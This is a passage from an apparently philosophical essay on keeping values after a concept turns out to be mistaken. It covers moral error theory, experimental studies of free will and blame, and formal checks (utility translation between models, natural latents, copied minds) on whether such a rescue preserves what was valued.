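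Someone could instead keep the value as a conditional wish. The mother can hope to see her son again if there is an afterlife. This does her little harm if she has other things to live for. If seeing him is all she cares about, she is in the same position as a widow who stakes everything on a one-in-a-million chance that ghosts exist. A conditional wish is even less useful in morality. Errol could resolve to do whatever is right, if anything is, but he thinks nothing is, so the resolution doesn't help him decide how to treat Rachel.

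Joyce recommends treating morality as a useful fiction. He compares this to a Sherlock Holmes enthusiast who runs around London pointing out where Holmes saw Moriarty, though she knows that Holmes never existed. Lutz replies that she would never run to Baker Street to warn Holmes of a plot. If Errol refrains from stealing only because of a story in which stealing is wrong, he is acting as if the story were true, and so deceiving himself. If the story doesn't affect what he does, it loses its main benefit. Lutz also objects that Errol's refusal to murder anyone is one of his deepest convictions, and that calling it a game trivialises it.

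In his later book, as Morris describes it, Joyce compares living by the fiction to being caught up in a movie. The error theorist's disbelief stays in the background, and the fiction can still stop him from deliberating endlessly, show that he shares his society's values, and protect him from temptation. Morris doubts that the fiction would be strong enough. The rules are supposed to feel final, but the error theorist knows that he adopted them because they were useful and can change them when they aren't.

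Lutz's dilemma seems too strict, since people sometimes get themselves to act by pretending. A man who keeps his clock ten minutes fast knows the real time, but seeing the clock may still hurry him out of the house. Morris's objection applies to him, though, because on the mornings when he most wants to stay in bed, he will remember that he has ten minutes to spare.

The philosopher Jonas Olson recommends that error theorists keep their moral beliefs in everyday life and think about the falsity of those beliefs only in settings such as a philosophy seminar. He thinks this is psychologically possible, just as you may know that a politician is a notorious liar and still find yourself believing her while she speaks. Lutz replies that you have then changed your mind until the speech ends. Someone who did this with morality would either hold contradictory beliefs or keep switching between them.

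Lutz's own proposal is to replace the old concept with a new one. You form the new concept by removing the commitment that nothing satisfies, then restate your convictions in terms of what is left. In the version he prefers, Errol stops believing that murder is wrong and believes instead that he disapproves of murder. If reasons come from desires, as this version assumes, his disapproval gives him a real reason not to kill anyone.

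Errol would go on using moral words, but he would be less honest. When he agrees with Rachel that the killer is awful, he knows she will think he means more than he does. Lutz doesn't think this matters much, because Rachel mainly wants to know whether Errol is as disgusted as she is. Errol could explain the substitution to her, but then he would be back in an awkward conversation. He would also find it harder to disagree with her. If she says that abortion is wrong and he says that it isn't, he has only reported his own attitude, which doesn't contradict her. Lutz replies that a clash of attitudes is enough disagreement for most everyday purposes.

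This is very close to a rescue, except that Lutz doesn't call what remains morality. As with Carlsmith's temple tribes, the difference may be mainly about a word. Lutz also notes that if the error theorist was wrong about which commitments are essential, she may have been following real moral reasons all along. So an agent that can't tell whether a candidate is good enough to count as the original doesn't have to decide before acting. If the candidate fills most of the original's role, the agent can adopt it and admit that it may be something new.

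Finally, an agent can try to create what is missing. Yudkowsky's aliens could build a better-informed Hive Queen, and a man who used to believe that the wicked are always punished can help set up honest courts. This takes time and money, and the result may fall far short of what he once believed in, since courts miss many criminals and convict some innocent people.

In other cases the project can't succeed. Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, however much they would like one, and nobody can supply the authority that Mackie thought was missing from the world. People can write and enforce laws, but the authority he had in mind would have to exist without anyone creating it.

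## A full case: free will and moral responsibility

A judge who sentences a burglar assumes that he chose to break in and could have chosen not to. But his decision was an event in his brain, and earlier events, going back to before he was born, may have fully caused it. *Determinism* is the view that everything happens this way, so that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. *Incompatibilists* think that nobody would be free or morally responsible if determinism were true, and *compatibilists* disagree. In this debate, *libertarians* are incompatibilists who think that people do have free will, because some of their choices aren't determined. (The name has nothing to do with the politics of Alice's parents.)

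Some physical events may happen by chance, but this wouldn't make the burglar any freer. If a random event in his brain made the difference, he had no more control over it than over his upbringing. The suspected error, then, is people's belief that their choices have a kind of freedom that neither causes nor chance could give them.

### What people believe

Since 2005, philosophers have run experiments to test whether ordinary people make this error. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) surveys the results. In one of the earliest experiments, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues told students about a supercomputer that has data on every law of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it calculates that he will rob a certain bank at a certain time, and he does. Of the students who read this, 83 percent said Jeremy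 was to blame. In a version where he saves a child instead, 88 percent said he deserved praise.

Predicting a choice is not the same as causing it, so the experimenters also tried a story about identical twins whose genes and upbringing completely cause their values. A selfish family adopts Fred, and a kind family adopts Barney. Sixty percent of the students blamed Fred for doing something wrong, and 64 percent praised Barney for doing something right.

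In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Nichols and Knobe found that people's answers depend heavily on the question. They described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including a man's decision to have French fries at lunch. Universe B is the same, except that nothing completely causes human decisions. Over 90 percent of the students thought our universe is more like B.

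The experimenters then asked some of the students whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86 percent said no. They told others about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72 percent said Bill was fully responsible. With a shorter version of the story, 50 percent said he could be fully responsible.

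Nichols and Knobe suspected that Bill's crime made people too angry to apply their own theory of responsibility. To test this, they compared a man who rapes a stranger with a man who cheats on his taxes, placing each man in Universe A for some students and Universe B for others. The table shows the percentage of students who said the man could be fully responsible.

| | Universe A (decisions determined) | Universe B (decisions not determined) |
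|---|---|---|
| Tax cheat | 23 | 89 |
| Rapist | 64 | 95 |

Anger doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. Inarimori and colleagues cite a study in which patients with a form of dementia that dulls emotion still gave compatibilist answers about specific crimes, and an analysis of 30 studies in which emotion made only a small difference. *Forget the Folk* suggests another motive. Its participants became less compatibilist after reading an argument that moral responsibility could survive without free will. Perhaps some people say that free will survives determinism because they want to keep holding wrongdoers responsible, in which case they are already attempting a rescue.

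The split between abstract and concrete questions also appears outside the United States. Most people surveyed in four countries gave the incompatibilist answer to the abstract question about Universe A: 75 percent in the United States, 72 percent in India, 68 percent in Colombia and 63 percent in Hong Kong. Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, surveyed 5,268 people in twenty countries and gave about half of them a version of Bill's story. They excluded the 31 percent of these readers who denied that earlier events had caused the murder. Among the rest, only 47 percent said Bill acted freely, but the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7 were 4.67 for his blameworthiness and 5.04 for the punishment he deserved.

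Many participants may have misunderstood determinism. Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, checked for three mistakes: thinking that what John wants has no effect on what he does, that he would have had the fries whatever had happened earlier, or that he could have chosen differently even if everything before his choice had been exactly the same. Of 585 participants, 81 percent made at least one of these mistakes. The study also did not reproduce the earlier results about Universe A. This time 58 percent said that people there could be blameworthy, and only about half thought that our universe is more like B.

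Cova and Martinez (2024), in *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?*, suspect that the questions were at fault. Under one scoring method, 90 percent of participants thought that John would have had the fries no matter what, and 57 percent thought that he might not have. Different people answered the two sets of questions, but if the groups were alike, at least 47 percent of people would accept both of these contradictory claims. More likely, participants read some of the questions differently from the experimenters.

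So the evidence doesn't show that everyone makes the suspected error, or that nobody does. The same person may be an incompatibilist about Universe A and a compatibilist about Bill. The error may not be mainly about determinism. *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs* reports surveys in the United States and Singapore in which belief in free will was most closely tied to the belief that the mind is separate from the body. The philosophers who disagree about what to do next mostly assume, for the sake of argument, that the ordinary idea of free will contains a serious mistake.

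### What to carry over

Someone who accepts that there is a mistake might still want to keep any of three things: the feeling of choosing, the practice of praising and blaming people, and what philosophers call *basic desert*, the claim that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if it does nobody any good. These three need not have the same successor.

The feeling of choosing seems the easiest to keep. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shaun Nichols thinks that people look for a cause of everything but can't find the causes of their own decisions by looking inward, so they conclude that there are none. If this is right, the belief in undetermined choice is a theory built on a factual mistake, and the person can rewind, dropping the theory and keeping the feeling. A diner who does this still has to choose between the soup and the salad, and choosing will feel much as it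 did before.

This assumes that the feeling doesn't already contain the mistake. When the diner feels that she could have had the salad, she may feel that she could have had it with everything else in the universe exactly the same, which determinism rules out. Or she may feel only that she could have had it if she had wanted to, or that she didn't yet know which she would choose. Determinism allows both. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono, 2026) reviews the arguments and experiments and concludes that the question is hard to settle. People's experiences may differ, and their theories may affect what they experience.

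Praise and blame have several candidate successors to the old idea of freedom:

- **Acting on one's own reasons without coercion.** A man who hits you because somebody is threatening to shoot him doesn't meet this condition.
- **Identifying with what one does.** In an experiment that Nichols and Knobe describe, kidnappers give a man a drug that forces him to obey an immoral order. Participants held him more responsible if he had wanted to do it all along.
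- **Responsiveness to reasons.** A burglar who would have walked away on seeing a police car has this ability to some degree. Someone with a compulsion to steal, who would have taken the same things in front of an officer, may not.

All of these are compatible with determinism, and they match many of the excuses people already accept. A defendant may say that he was threatened or that he didn't know the gun was loaded, but hardly anyone offers as an excuse that the laws of physics determined what he did.

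Being able to do otherwise may matter less than it seems to. Hannikainen and colleagues told their other participants about Martin, who decides on his own to kill a friend. Unknown to him, scientists have put a chip in his brain, which they would have used to make him do it if he had decided not to. About 82 percent said Martin acted freely, though he would have killed his friend either way.

The ordinary concept of free will may also allow for a successor. *Hot Off The Press* (Bauer 2026) announces Andrew James Latham's book *Indirect Freedom*, which develops the idea that this concept is conditional. Under such a concept, free will might be the power to make undetermined choices if anyone has that power, and responsiveness to reasons if nobody does. People who discovered that determinism is true would then learn which kind of free will they have, and they would have nothing to rescue.

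Basic desert is the hardest of the three to keep. If causes from before someone's birth guaranteed that he would ignore reasons, it isn't clear that his being able to respond to them could make his suffering good.

### Whether free will exists

One could try to avoid these choices by asking whether "free will" refers to anything. Mark Heller (1996) and Susan Hurley (2000) did early work on how theories of reference affect the answer, as Kelly McCormick notes in *Free Will, Responsibility, and Reference* (2022).

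McCormick's *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will* (2022) describes an argument by Heller that starts from an example of Putnam's, similar to Kripke's demon cats. Putnam thought that if all cats turned out to be robots controlled from Mars, people should say that cats are robots, because "cat" refers to whatever kind of thing the familiar examples belong to. Heller suggests treating free will the same way. Philosophers should collect clear examples of free action, such as choosing a dessert, and investigate what they have in common. If it turns out to be responsiveness to reasons, then that is what free will has always been. A philosopher who objects that this doesn't match our concept of free will makes the same mistake as someone who objects that cats can't be robots because our concept of a cat is of an animal.

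This works only if the examples have something important in common, and Oisín Deery has since argued that they do. Even if they do, Heller's argument doesn't show that what they share can make someone deserve to suffer.

Nichols (2013), in *Free Will and Error*, takes a middle position, which he developed further in a later book. He thinks "free will" can refer either descriptively or causally, depending on the conversation. On this view, the philosopher Galen Strawson is right that free will doesn't exist, because he means that nothing fits the usual description. Manuel Vargas is also right to say that free will exists but isn't what we thought, since he is talking about an ability that people really have. Because neither usage is a mistake, Nichols thinks people may choose between them based on their practical interests.

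The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this changes how people talk and very little else. Nichols defends moral anger and retribution whichever way people use the term. He adds that reminding ourselves that our choices are determined may restrain harsh punishment, but any compatibilist could say the same. The reviewer also points out that if people believe in undetermined choices only because they can't see the causes, the belief is unjustified but not necessarily false.

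Caruso (2015), in *Free will eliminativism*, argues that "free will exists" is false on both readings. On the descriptive reading, it is false because nothing fits the description, as Nichols already assumes. On the causal reading, its truth depends on what people were naming when they introduced the term, and Caruso thinks they were naming the experience of acting freely. People who responded to reasons as well as we do, but always felt as patients with anarchic hand syndrome do when a hand seems to act by itself, would probably never have thought of free will.

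Caruso considers other things that people might have been naming when they spoke of "free will." He doubts that it was responsiveness to reasons, which is only part of how people long ago thought of themselves. He also thinks it probably wasn't whatever justifies blame, because cultures disagree too much about what does. In some societies, a family may avenge a murder by killing one of the murderer's relatives, who had no control over the crime. The remaining candidate is the experience of acting freely. Caruso and Nichols have both argued that this is an experience of making undetermined choices. Caruso concludes that if nobody makes such choices, "free will" refers to nothing.

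But the experience itself is real, so a word that simply named it would refer to something, as "pain" does. To reach his conclusion, Caruso has to say that "free will" named the kind of choice people seemed to be experiencing, which brings back a description. McCormick makes a similar objection and adds that even if people failed to name anything the first time, they can try again with the same word.

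This second attempt is central to Vargas's view, which he calls denotational revisionism. Vargas would admit that the old concept contains an error and openly attach the term to a similar kind of agency that people do have. Changing the meaning quietly would be cheating, as it was when the landlord handed out sweaters, but changing it openly doesn't make the new concept an adequate successor. A judge who used to justify long sentences by saying that criminals could have chosen otherwise, with everything else exactly the same, can't keep passing the same sentences under the revised concept without a new justification.

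### Blame and punishment

McCormick accepts, for the sake of argument, that "free will" can refer in either way, but thinks people should choose the reading that serves the more important moral concern. Her first example is Anne, a village healer at the time of the witch trials. A scholar interested in herbal medicine uses "witch" to mean a woman with Anne's sort of knowledge. When he says Anne is a witch, he may be speaking truly, but he could get her burned. Saving innocent people matters more than learning about herbs, so McCormick thinks everyone should use the descriptive reading, on which there are no witches.

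McCormick thinks the more important concern favors saying that people have free will. Vlad, a dictator, has invaded a neighboring country, bombed its hospitals and ordered his troops to assault civilians. Yulia, whose only child died in an airstrike, tells a war crimes tribunal that Vlad acted freely and is to blame. His lawyers reply that nobody is free in the sense needed to deserve punishment. If Nichols is right, both statements can be true, but the tribunal can't find Vlad both innocent and guilty. McCormick would side with Yulia. She thinks that wronging someone implies that they don't matter much, and that failing to hold the wrongdoer responsible can reinforce that message. In her view, protecting and defending victims matters more than avoiding the risk that wrongdoers will suffer undeservedly.

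This is a good reason for the tribunal to condemn Vlad, but a weaker reason for making him suffer, because McCormick allows that his lawyers may be right that he doesn't deserve it in the basic sense. If the tribunal announces that Vlad acted freely, many people may also understand this in the old sense and conclude that he deserves whatever happens to him, much as Anne's neighbors would misunderstand the scholar in McCormick's own witch example. McCormick would answer that the cases differ because nobody is harmed if people stop talking about witches, whereas victims are harmed if people stop holding wrongdoers responsible.

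Those who deny free will also want to protect victims. Caruso and the philosopher Derk Pereboom would treat dangerous criminals somewhat like carriers of a deadly disease, whom the state may quarantine even though they have done nothing to deserve it. They base this on the right to self-defense. One worry is that this might also justify locking up people who are dangerous but haven't yet committed a crime. McCormick challenges them to say what one could tell Yulia if Vlad went unpunished. One might tell her that the court has publicly recognized what he did to her and that he will never be able to do it again, but she may reasonably feel that this isn't enough.

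The practical differences are clearest if Vlad is no longer dangerous. Suppose he has lost his army and is too ill to hurt anyone.

| | Did Vlad act freely? | Blame | Punishment now that he is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols | Yes on one reading, no on another | Keep it, including moral anger | Retribution can still be justified |
| Caruso | No | Give up blame that assumes he deserves to suffer | Self-defense gives little reason to confine him |
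| McCormick | Yes | Keep it, in order to defend his victims | Punish him, even if he may not deserve it in the basic sense |
| Vargas | Yes, in a revised sense | Keep what the revised concept can justify | It needs a justification that doesn't rely on the old concept |

Nichols and McCormick disagree about whether the lawyers' statement is acceptable, but both would allow the tribunal to punish Vlad. Nichols and Caruso both assume that nobody makes undetermined choices, yet they would treat him very differently. People's views on what should happen to Vlad therefore depend on more than whether they say free will exists.

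Some of the disagreements are about facts. Libertarians think that some choices aren't determined, and Caruso's argument requires that the experience of choosing be an experience of undetermined choice. Whether victims recover better when the people who hurt them suffer is also a factual question. Others are about nearness, such as whether responsiveness to reasons is close enough to what people meant by "free will" to take over the name. How people use the term may not settle this, and they can choose whether to apply it, as they did with "straight line".

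Two people could agree about all of this and still disagree about whether Vlad deserves to suffer. He understood the reasons not to bomb a hospital and ignored them. One person may think this is enough for him to deserve it, while the other may think it isn't, because Vlad didn't create the character that made him ignore those reasons. This is a disagreement about value, so they can't settle it by deciding how to use the word "free".

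They can each ask why they believed in desert. If someone thought criminals deserve to suffer only because nothing outside them determined their choices, then none of the candidates will do, and this person should give up basic desert if determinism is true. If someone thought so because criminals knowingly hurt people, this person can keep the belief, since determinism doesn't change that.

Such a person may still have doubts for other reasons. Nichols and Knobe mention an essay by the philosopher Gary Watson about Robert Harris, a murderer who showed no remorse. Watson describes the murders in detail, and then the horrible abuse Harris suffered as a child. A reader who wanted Harris to suffer after the first part may be less sure after the second, without having changed their mind about determinism.

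## Checking what the rescue preserved

Someone who has found a successor to the concept of free will or warmth may still wonder whether it preserves the original value. For models as small as the corridor, we can say exactly what is preserved.

### What a translation guarantees

Let φ map each state of the new model to a single state of the old one. A new state *j* is then worth *U*(φ(*j*)), the value of the old state it maps to. So if the agent preferred *a* to *b*, it will prefer every new state that maps to *a* over every new state that maps to *b*. Its preferences among risky plans carry over too, because a gamble over new states has the same expected value as the corresponding gamble over old states.

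This guarantee holds for every such φ, including terrible ones. If φ sent freezing houses to "warm house" and heated houses to "cold house", the warmth-lovers would still prefer whatever φ sends to "warm house", so they would open their windows in January to make their houses freeze. The guarantee is also useless if φ sends no new state to the one the agent wanted. The widow can still rank a visit from her husband's ghost above a quiet night, but nothing in her new model counts as a visit.

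Even a sensible φ gives the same value to all new states that correspond to the same old state, so the agent is indifferent to whatever distinguishes them. For example, a cook's old model has one state for a dinner of boiled crab. Zoologists then discover that her crabs belong to two species that look and behave alike, even when boiled. After studying the animals' nerves, they conclude that one species feels pain and the other has only reflexes.

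| New state | Old state that φ sends it to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Boiled crab that felt pain | Boiled crab | 3 |
| Boiled crab that felt nothing | Boiled crab | 3 |
| Vegetable soup | Vegetable soup | 2 |
| No dinner | No dinner | 0 |

By these numbers, the cook should buy whichever crab is a penny cheaper, even if it is one that feels pain. Most people would rather pay the extra penny for one that doesn't. The translation also applies her old preference for crab over soup to the crabs that feel pain, though she formed it without knowing that any of them did. If the crab's pain would take 2 off the value of the dinner for her, that dinner is worth only 1, so she should have the soup and would want to reverse the ranking that the translation preserved.

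No choice of φ can fix this properly, because her old model has only one number for boiled crab. The machine that had to decide about carbon-14 was in a similar position. She has to bring in something else she cares about, such as her dislike of hurting dogs, and decide whether it extends to crabs. A search like de Blanc's wouldn't prompt her to do this, because it scores a map by its predictions and the two kinds of crab behave identically.

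She can't examine every difference that φ ignores. Any two boiled crabs differ in the positions of their molecules, and almost none of those differences matter to anyone. It is more practical to ask whether, according to the new theory, states of equal value differ in some way that she would care about in another setting, as she clearly would about pain.

### Losses from repeated translation

The guarantee no longer covers every state if φ blends old states, as it does for the middle of the five-location corridor. One blurred location may be harmless, but the blurring could add up if the agent revises its model many times. Going from the four-location model to the five-location model and back shows how quickly the blurring can add up.

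The table below is the product φφ<sup>−1</sup>, calculated from the two maps de Blanc printed. Each column gives the probability of returning to each old location after starting from a particular one.

| | From old 1 (left end) | From old 2 | From old 3 | From old 4 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back to old 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Back to old 2 | 0 | 0.851 | 0.142 | 0 |
| Back to old 3 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.855 | 0 |
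| Back to old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

De Blanc's version of this table has 0.137 in the top row where this one has 0.001. This must be a mistake, because each column should add up to 1, apart from rounding, and with 0.137 the third column adds up to 1.136. With the error, an agent that wanted only the left end would appear to have acquired a mild liking for the third location after one round trip.

A location's value after a round trip is the average of the previous values, weighted by the probabilities in its column. If an agent values the second location at 1 and every other location at 0, then after one round trip the second location is worth 0.851 and the third is worth 0.142. After another, the second is worth 0.851 × 0.851 + 0.134 × 0.142, or 0.743.

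| Round trips | Value of second location | Value of third location |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.851 | 0.142 |
| 2 | 0.743 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.665 | 0.314 |
| 10 | 0.468 | 0.454 |

After ten round trips, the agent hardly cares which of the two locations it is in. An agent that values only the right end would lose nothing, because that value stays at 1 after any number of round trips.

Real agents don't switch back and forth between the same two models, but each new theory could add some blurring. An agent can keep the blurring from accumulating by saving its original model and utility function and translating from those each time, instead of from the latest translation. De Blanc hopes to translate a utility function into a whole family of models in advance, which would have the same advantage. Similarly, a person can go back to what they liked about hot baths, rather than to their latest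 theory of what is good about them. But a direct map from a very old model to a very new one may be harder to find than a series of small steps.

### When two models must share a concept

An agent can also check its concepts one at a time. Wentworth and Lorell call a concept a *natural latent* of two parts of the world if it meets their two conditions, mediation and redundancy. They prove that if two theories make the same predictions about the two parts, and each theory has a natural latent for them, then each latent can be computed from the other. An agent that moves a value from one of these concepts to the other therefore loses no information.

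For example, a host tosses a coin to decide whether a party will be indoors or in the garden, then writes to two guests, adding different gossip to each letter. You can learn the venue from either letter (redundancy), and once you know the venue, you can't learn anything about one letter from the other (mediation). One guest may think of the news as "garden or no garden" and the other as "coat or no coat", but the two concepts always match.

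Now suppose the host is slightly careless, and one time in a hundred chooses the venue in the second letter by tossing the coin again. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows that in a case like this, there is no informative concept that both guests can work out with certainty from their own letters. Suppose the guests labeled their letters so that the labels always matched. Because every combination of letters is now possible, the first guest's "indoors" letter would need the same label as both of the letters the second guest might receive, and so would the first guest's "garden" letter. All the labels would be the same and carry no information, even though the letters still share 0.955 bits of information out of a possible 1.

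Observations nearly always contain some noise, so in practice the conditions hold only approximately. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) works out how good the approximation can be. In one of its examples, two people each roll the same loaded die many times. The die's bias fully explains why their results are alike, but neither person can work it out exactly. Seeing the other person's rolls would double the sample and halve the variance of the estimate, which is worth

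½ × log<sub>2</sub>(variance before ÷ variance after) = ½ × log<sub>2</sub> 2 = ½ bit

of extra information. This stays close to half a bit however long they go on rolling.

An agent can't judge how serious a loss is from the number of bits alone. Half a bit is half of the whole message about the party, but after a million rolls each, it concerns roughly the fourth decimal place of the chance of a six, which wouldn't matter to anyone placing a bet. Losing half a bit about whether an animal is in pain could matter a great deal.

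Some concepts are partly random, as when a person's verdict on a borderline case might go either way. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, proved that if such a concept nearly meets the conditions, then so does some definite concept that can be computed from the observations. The definite concept's total error is at most 1,771 times as large, a bound that others soon lowered to 96. Even so, a total error of 0.01 bits could become 0.96, nearly as much as the venue of the party. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2, which would make the result far more useful.

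The theorem also requires the two theories to agree exactly in their predictions about the two parts. This limit is more of a problem for an agent in a crisis, because people often adopt a new theory for its different predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows what can happen when the theories agree only approximately. Two engineers, for example, might consider a cable that carries a million-bit message. One is almost certain that the message comes out unchanged, but allows a chance of about one in a quadrillion that the output is unrelated to the input. The other reverses these probabilities. The natural latent is the entire message for the first engineer and empty for the second, even though about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to move either to the other's view.

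A commenter on that post doubted that this was a defect, since a short scientific paper can rightly lead researchers to reorganize their whole picture of the brain. This is a reasonable defense of the engineers, but it doesn't reassure an agent that hoped its concepts would be safe as long as its predictions changed only a little. In a discussion of their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell accept that the theorem can fail in this way, though they have another version of the theory that doesn't.

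A person's model also contains many concepts at different levels. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural* (2026) describes a more general theory by Sam Eisenstat, in which each concept is attached to the set of observations it helps to explain. In a model of an orchard, one concept might describe the soil, which affects every tree, and another might describe the variety of apple in a particular row. If two models are ideally organized, each concept in one can be computed from its counterpart in the other and the broader concepts above that counterpart. Someone translating "a good year for this variety" might therefore also need the new theory's account of the soil. Wentworth and Lorell's result is the special case with one concept and nothing above it.

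A concept that two models must share may still not be the one the agent values, because the utility function appears nowhere in the theorem. The cook and the zoologists will share the concept of a crab in the pot, since she can see or hear that one is there. But whether the crab is in pain makes no difference to what she sees or hears, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they share a concept of its pain, which may be what she most wants to know about. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's paper made the same point more generally, that people often care about things ordinary sensors can't detect.

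### Whether familiar judgments come out as before

Nobody has a matrix for their feelings about kindness, so people need rougher checks. According to the Arbital essay, a successful rescue "adds up to moral normality". Someone who thought a warm summer was better than a cold winter should still think so after learning what heat is. Yudkowsky approves of this because he doesn't think a moral philosophy is supposed to be amazing.

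One way to apply the check is to write down some firm judgments before changing anything and review them afterward. The judgments need to be recorded beforehand because a rescue that goes wrong can also change the person who inspects it. The agent that erased its feelings about warmth would see nothing wrong with a cold winter. A written list would reveal this mistake, as well as that of the man who valued caloric and now prefers a freezing house full of charged batteries to a warm one.

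Some judgments ought to change. Yudkowsky makes an exception for changes that clearly and explicitly correct an error, so it seems sensible to ask for a specific reason whenever a judgment changes. If the cook switches to soup, she can explain that she has learned some crabs feel pain. The man with the batteries can offer only that electric charge resembles caloric, but caloric was never what he liked about warm rooms.

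The check is much worse at detecting what a rescue has left out. If the cook ignored the zoologists, every dinner on her list would keep its old place and she would pass perfectly. The check also protects old wrongs, since a slave owner's firm judgments might include that his slaves owe him obedience, and a rescue that passed perfectly would keep that judgment too. The comparison with saving the phenomena is weak here, because astronomers had far better reason to trust that the Sun appears to rise than the slave owner had to trust his views about slaves.

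### Whether the agent would recoil

A person can also look at the world that the rescued values would lead to and see whether it horrifies them. They might recognize a horror they would never have thought to list. Yudkowsky considered this check for choosing between policies for a machine, with one person allowed to look and answer yes or no.

A single yes-or-no answer contains very little information. It can decide between two policies, but choosing among eight would take at least three answers, and none of them would show what was wrong.

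The person who looks can also miss something terrible. Suppose the machine's version of human values gave no weight to whether anyone feels anything, and the machine had replaced every person and animal with an unfeeling look-alike. A visitor would see cheerful crowds and well-fed dogs and report that all was well. The visitor would recoil only if told about the replacement, and the machine might leave that out as unimportant. The check therefore fails in the same case as the ranking guarantee, when two states look the same but differ in something that matters.

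The ancient Greeks in Yudkowsky's objection might have rejected our future because it places so little value on a glorious death in battle. Some of them might have changed their minds after thinking about it. In Homer's Odyssey, the dead Achilles, who had chosen glory over a long life, tells Odysseus that he would rather be a poor man's hired hand than king of all the dead.

But a Greek might know all the facts, think the matter over, and still believe that nothing better can happen to a man than a glorious death. Most people today don't share that value, so his horror at our world would be an accurate sign that the value has been lost. The objection shows that horror is a poor test of whether a future is good, but horror is a better test of whether the future has kept what a particular person cares about, which is what someone checking a rescue wants to know first.

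The person can then ask what is causing the reaction. Someone horrified by cremation because they think the dead will need their bodies has a reason to discount the horror if they give up that belief. If the person can't find a mistaken belief behind their reaction, they should take the loss more seriously.

People can also fail to recoil from a change because it came gradually. On each round trip, the corridor agent loses about 30 percent of its remaining preference for the second location over the third. It might tolerate any one of these losses, but after ten round trips almost none of the preference is left. The right comparison is with the values it started with, not those it had just before the latest revision.

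### Copied and merged minds

Both informal checks require people to have some reaction to the case they are considering. Dai worried about a future in which minds can be copied or merged, where people's old judgments may give them no guidance.

A hypothetical village of a hundred people decides everything by majority vote. One woman makes 150 copies of herself. If every copy has a vote, she and her copies can win every election by 151 to 99. If they all share one vote, a copy who has spent thirty years on another street, with her own family and opinions, has 1/151 of a vote. Both rules match the result of every election the village has held, so both pass the normality check. A map back to the old model doesn't settle the question either, because that model contains no copies. φ would have to treat the woman and her copies as 151 ordinary villagers or as one, which is what the villagers disagree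 about.

People deciding whether copies should vote can go back to their reasons for giving people votes. If everyone should have a vote because the laws affect them, each copy should have one. If votes are meant to stop anyone from gaining power over their neighbors just by deciding to, copies shouldn't each have one, because people could then gain votes by making copies. Many people would accept both reasons, and they never had to choose between them until someone made copies.

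Pain raises the same problem. Suppose a thousand copies of one patient, all having exactly the same experiences, have a mild headache, while a stranger has a migraine ten times as bad. Two nurses who have agreed about every patient they have ever treated could still disagree about whom to treat first. One counts a thousand headaches and treats the copies, since their combined pain is a hundred times the stranger's. The other thinks there is only one headache, occurring in a thousand places, and treats the stranger.

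Merging is no easier. If two people with different spouses became one person, it would be unclear whom that person was married to, and whether either spouse should grieve. People may react only weakly to such a story, or react differently depending on how it is told, so asking whether they recoil is unlikely to help much. They would have to extend their values to cover the case, and it would be wise to start discussing how before any copied person claims the right to vote.
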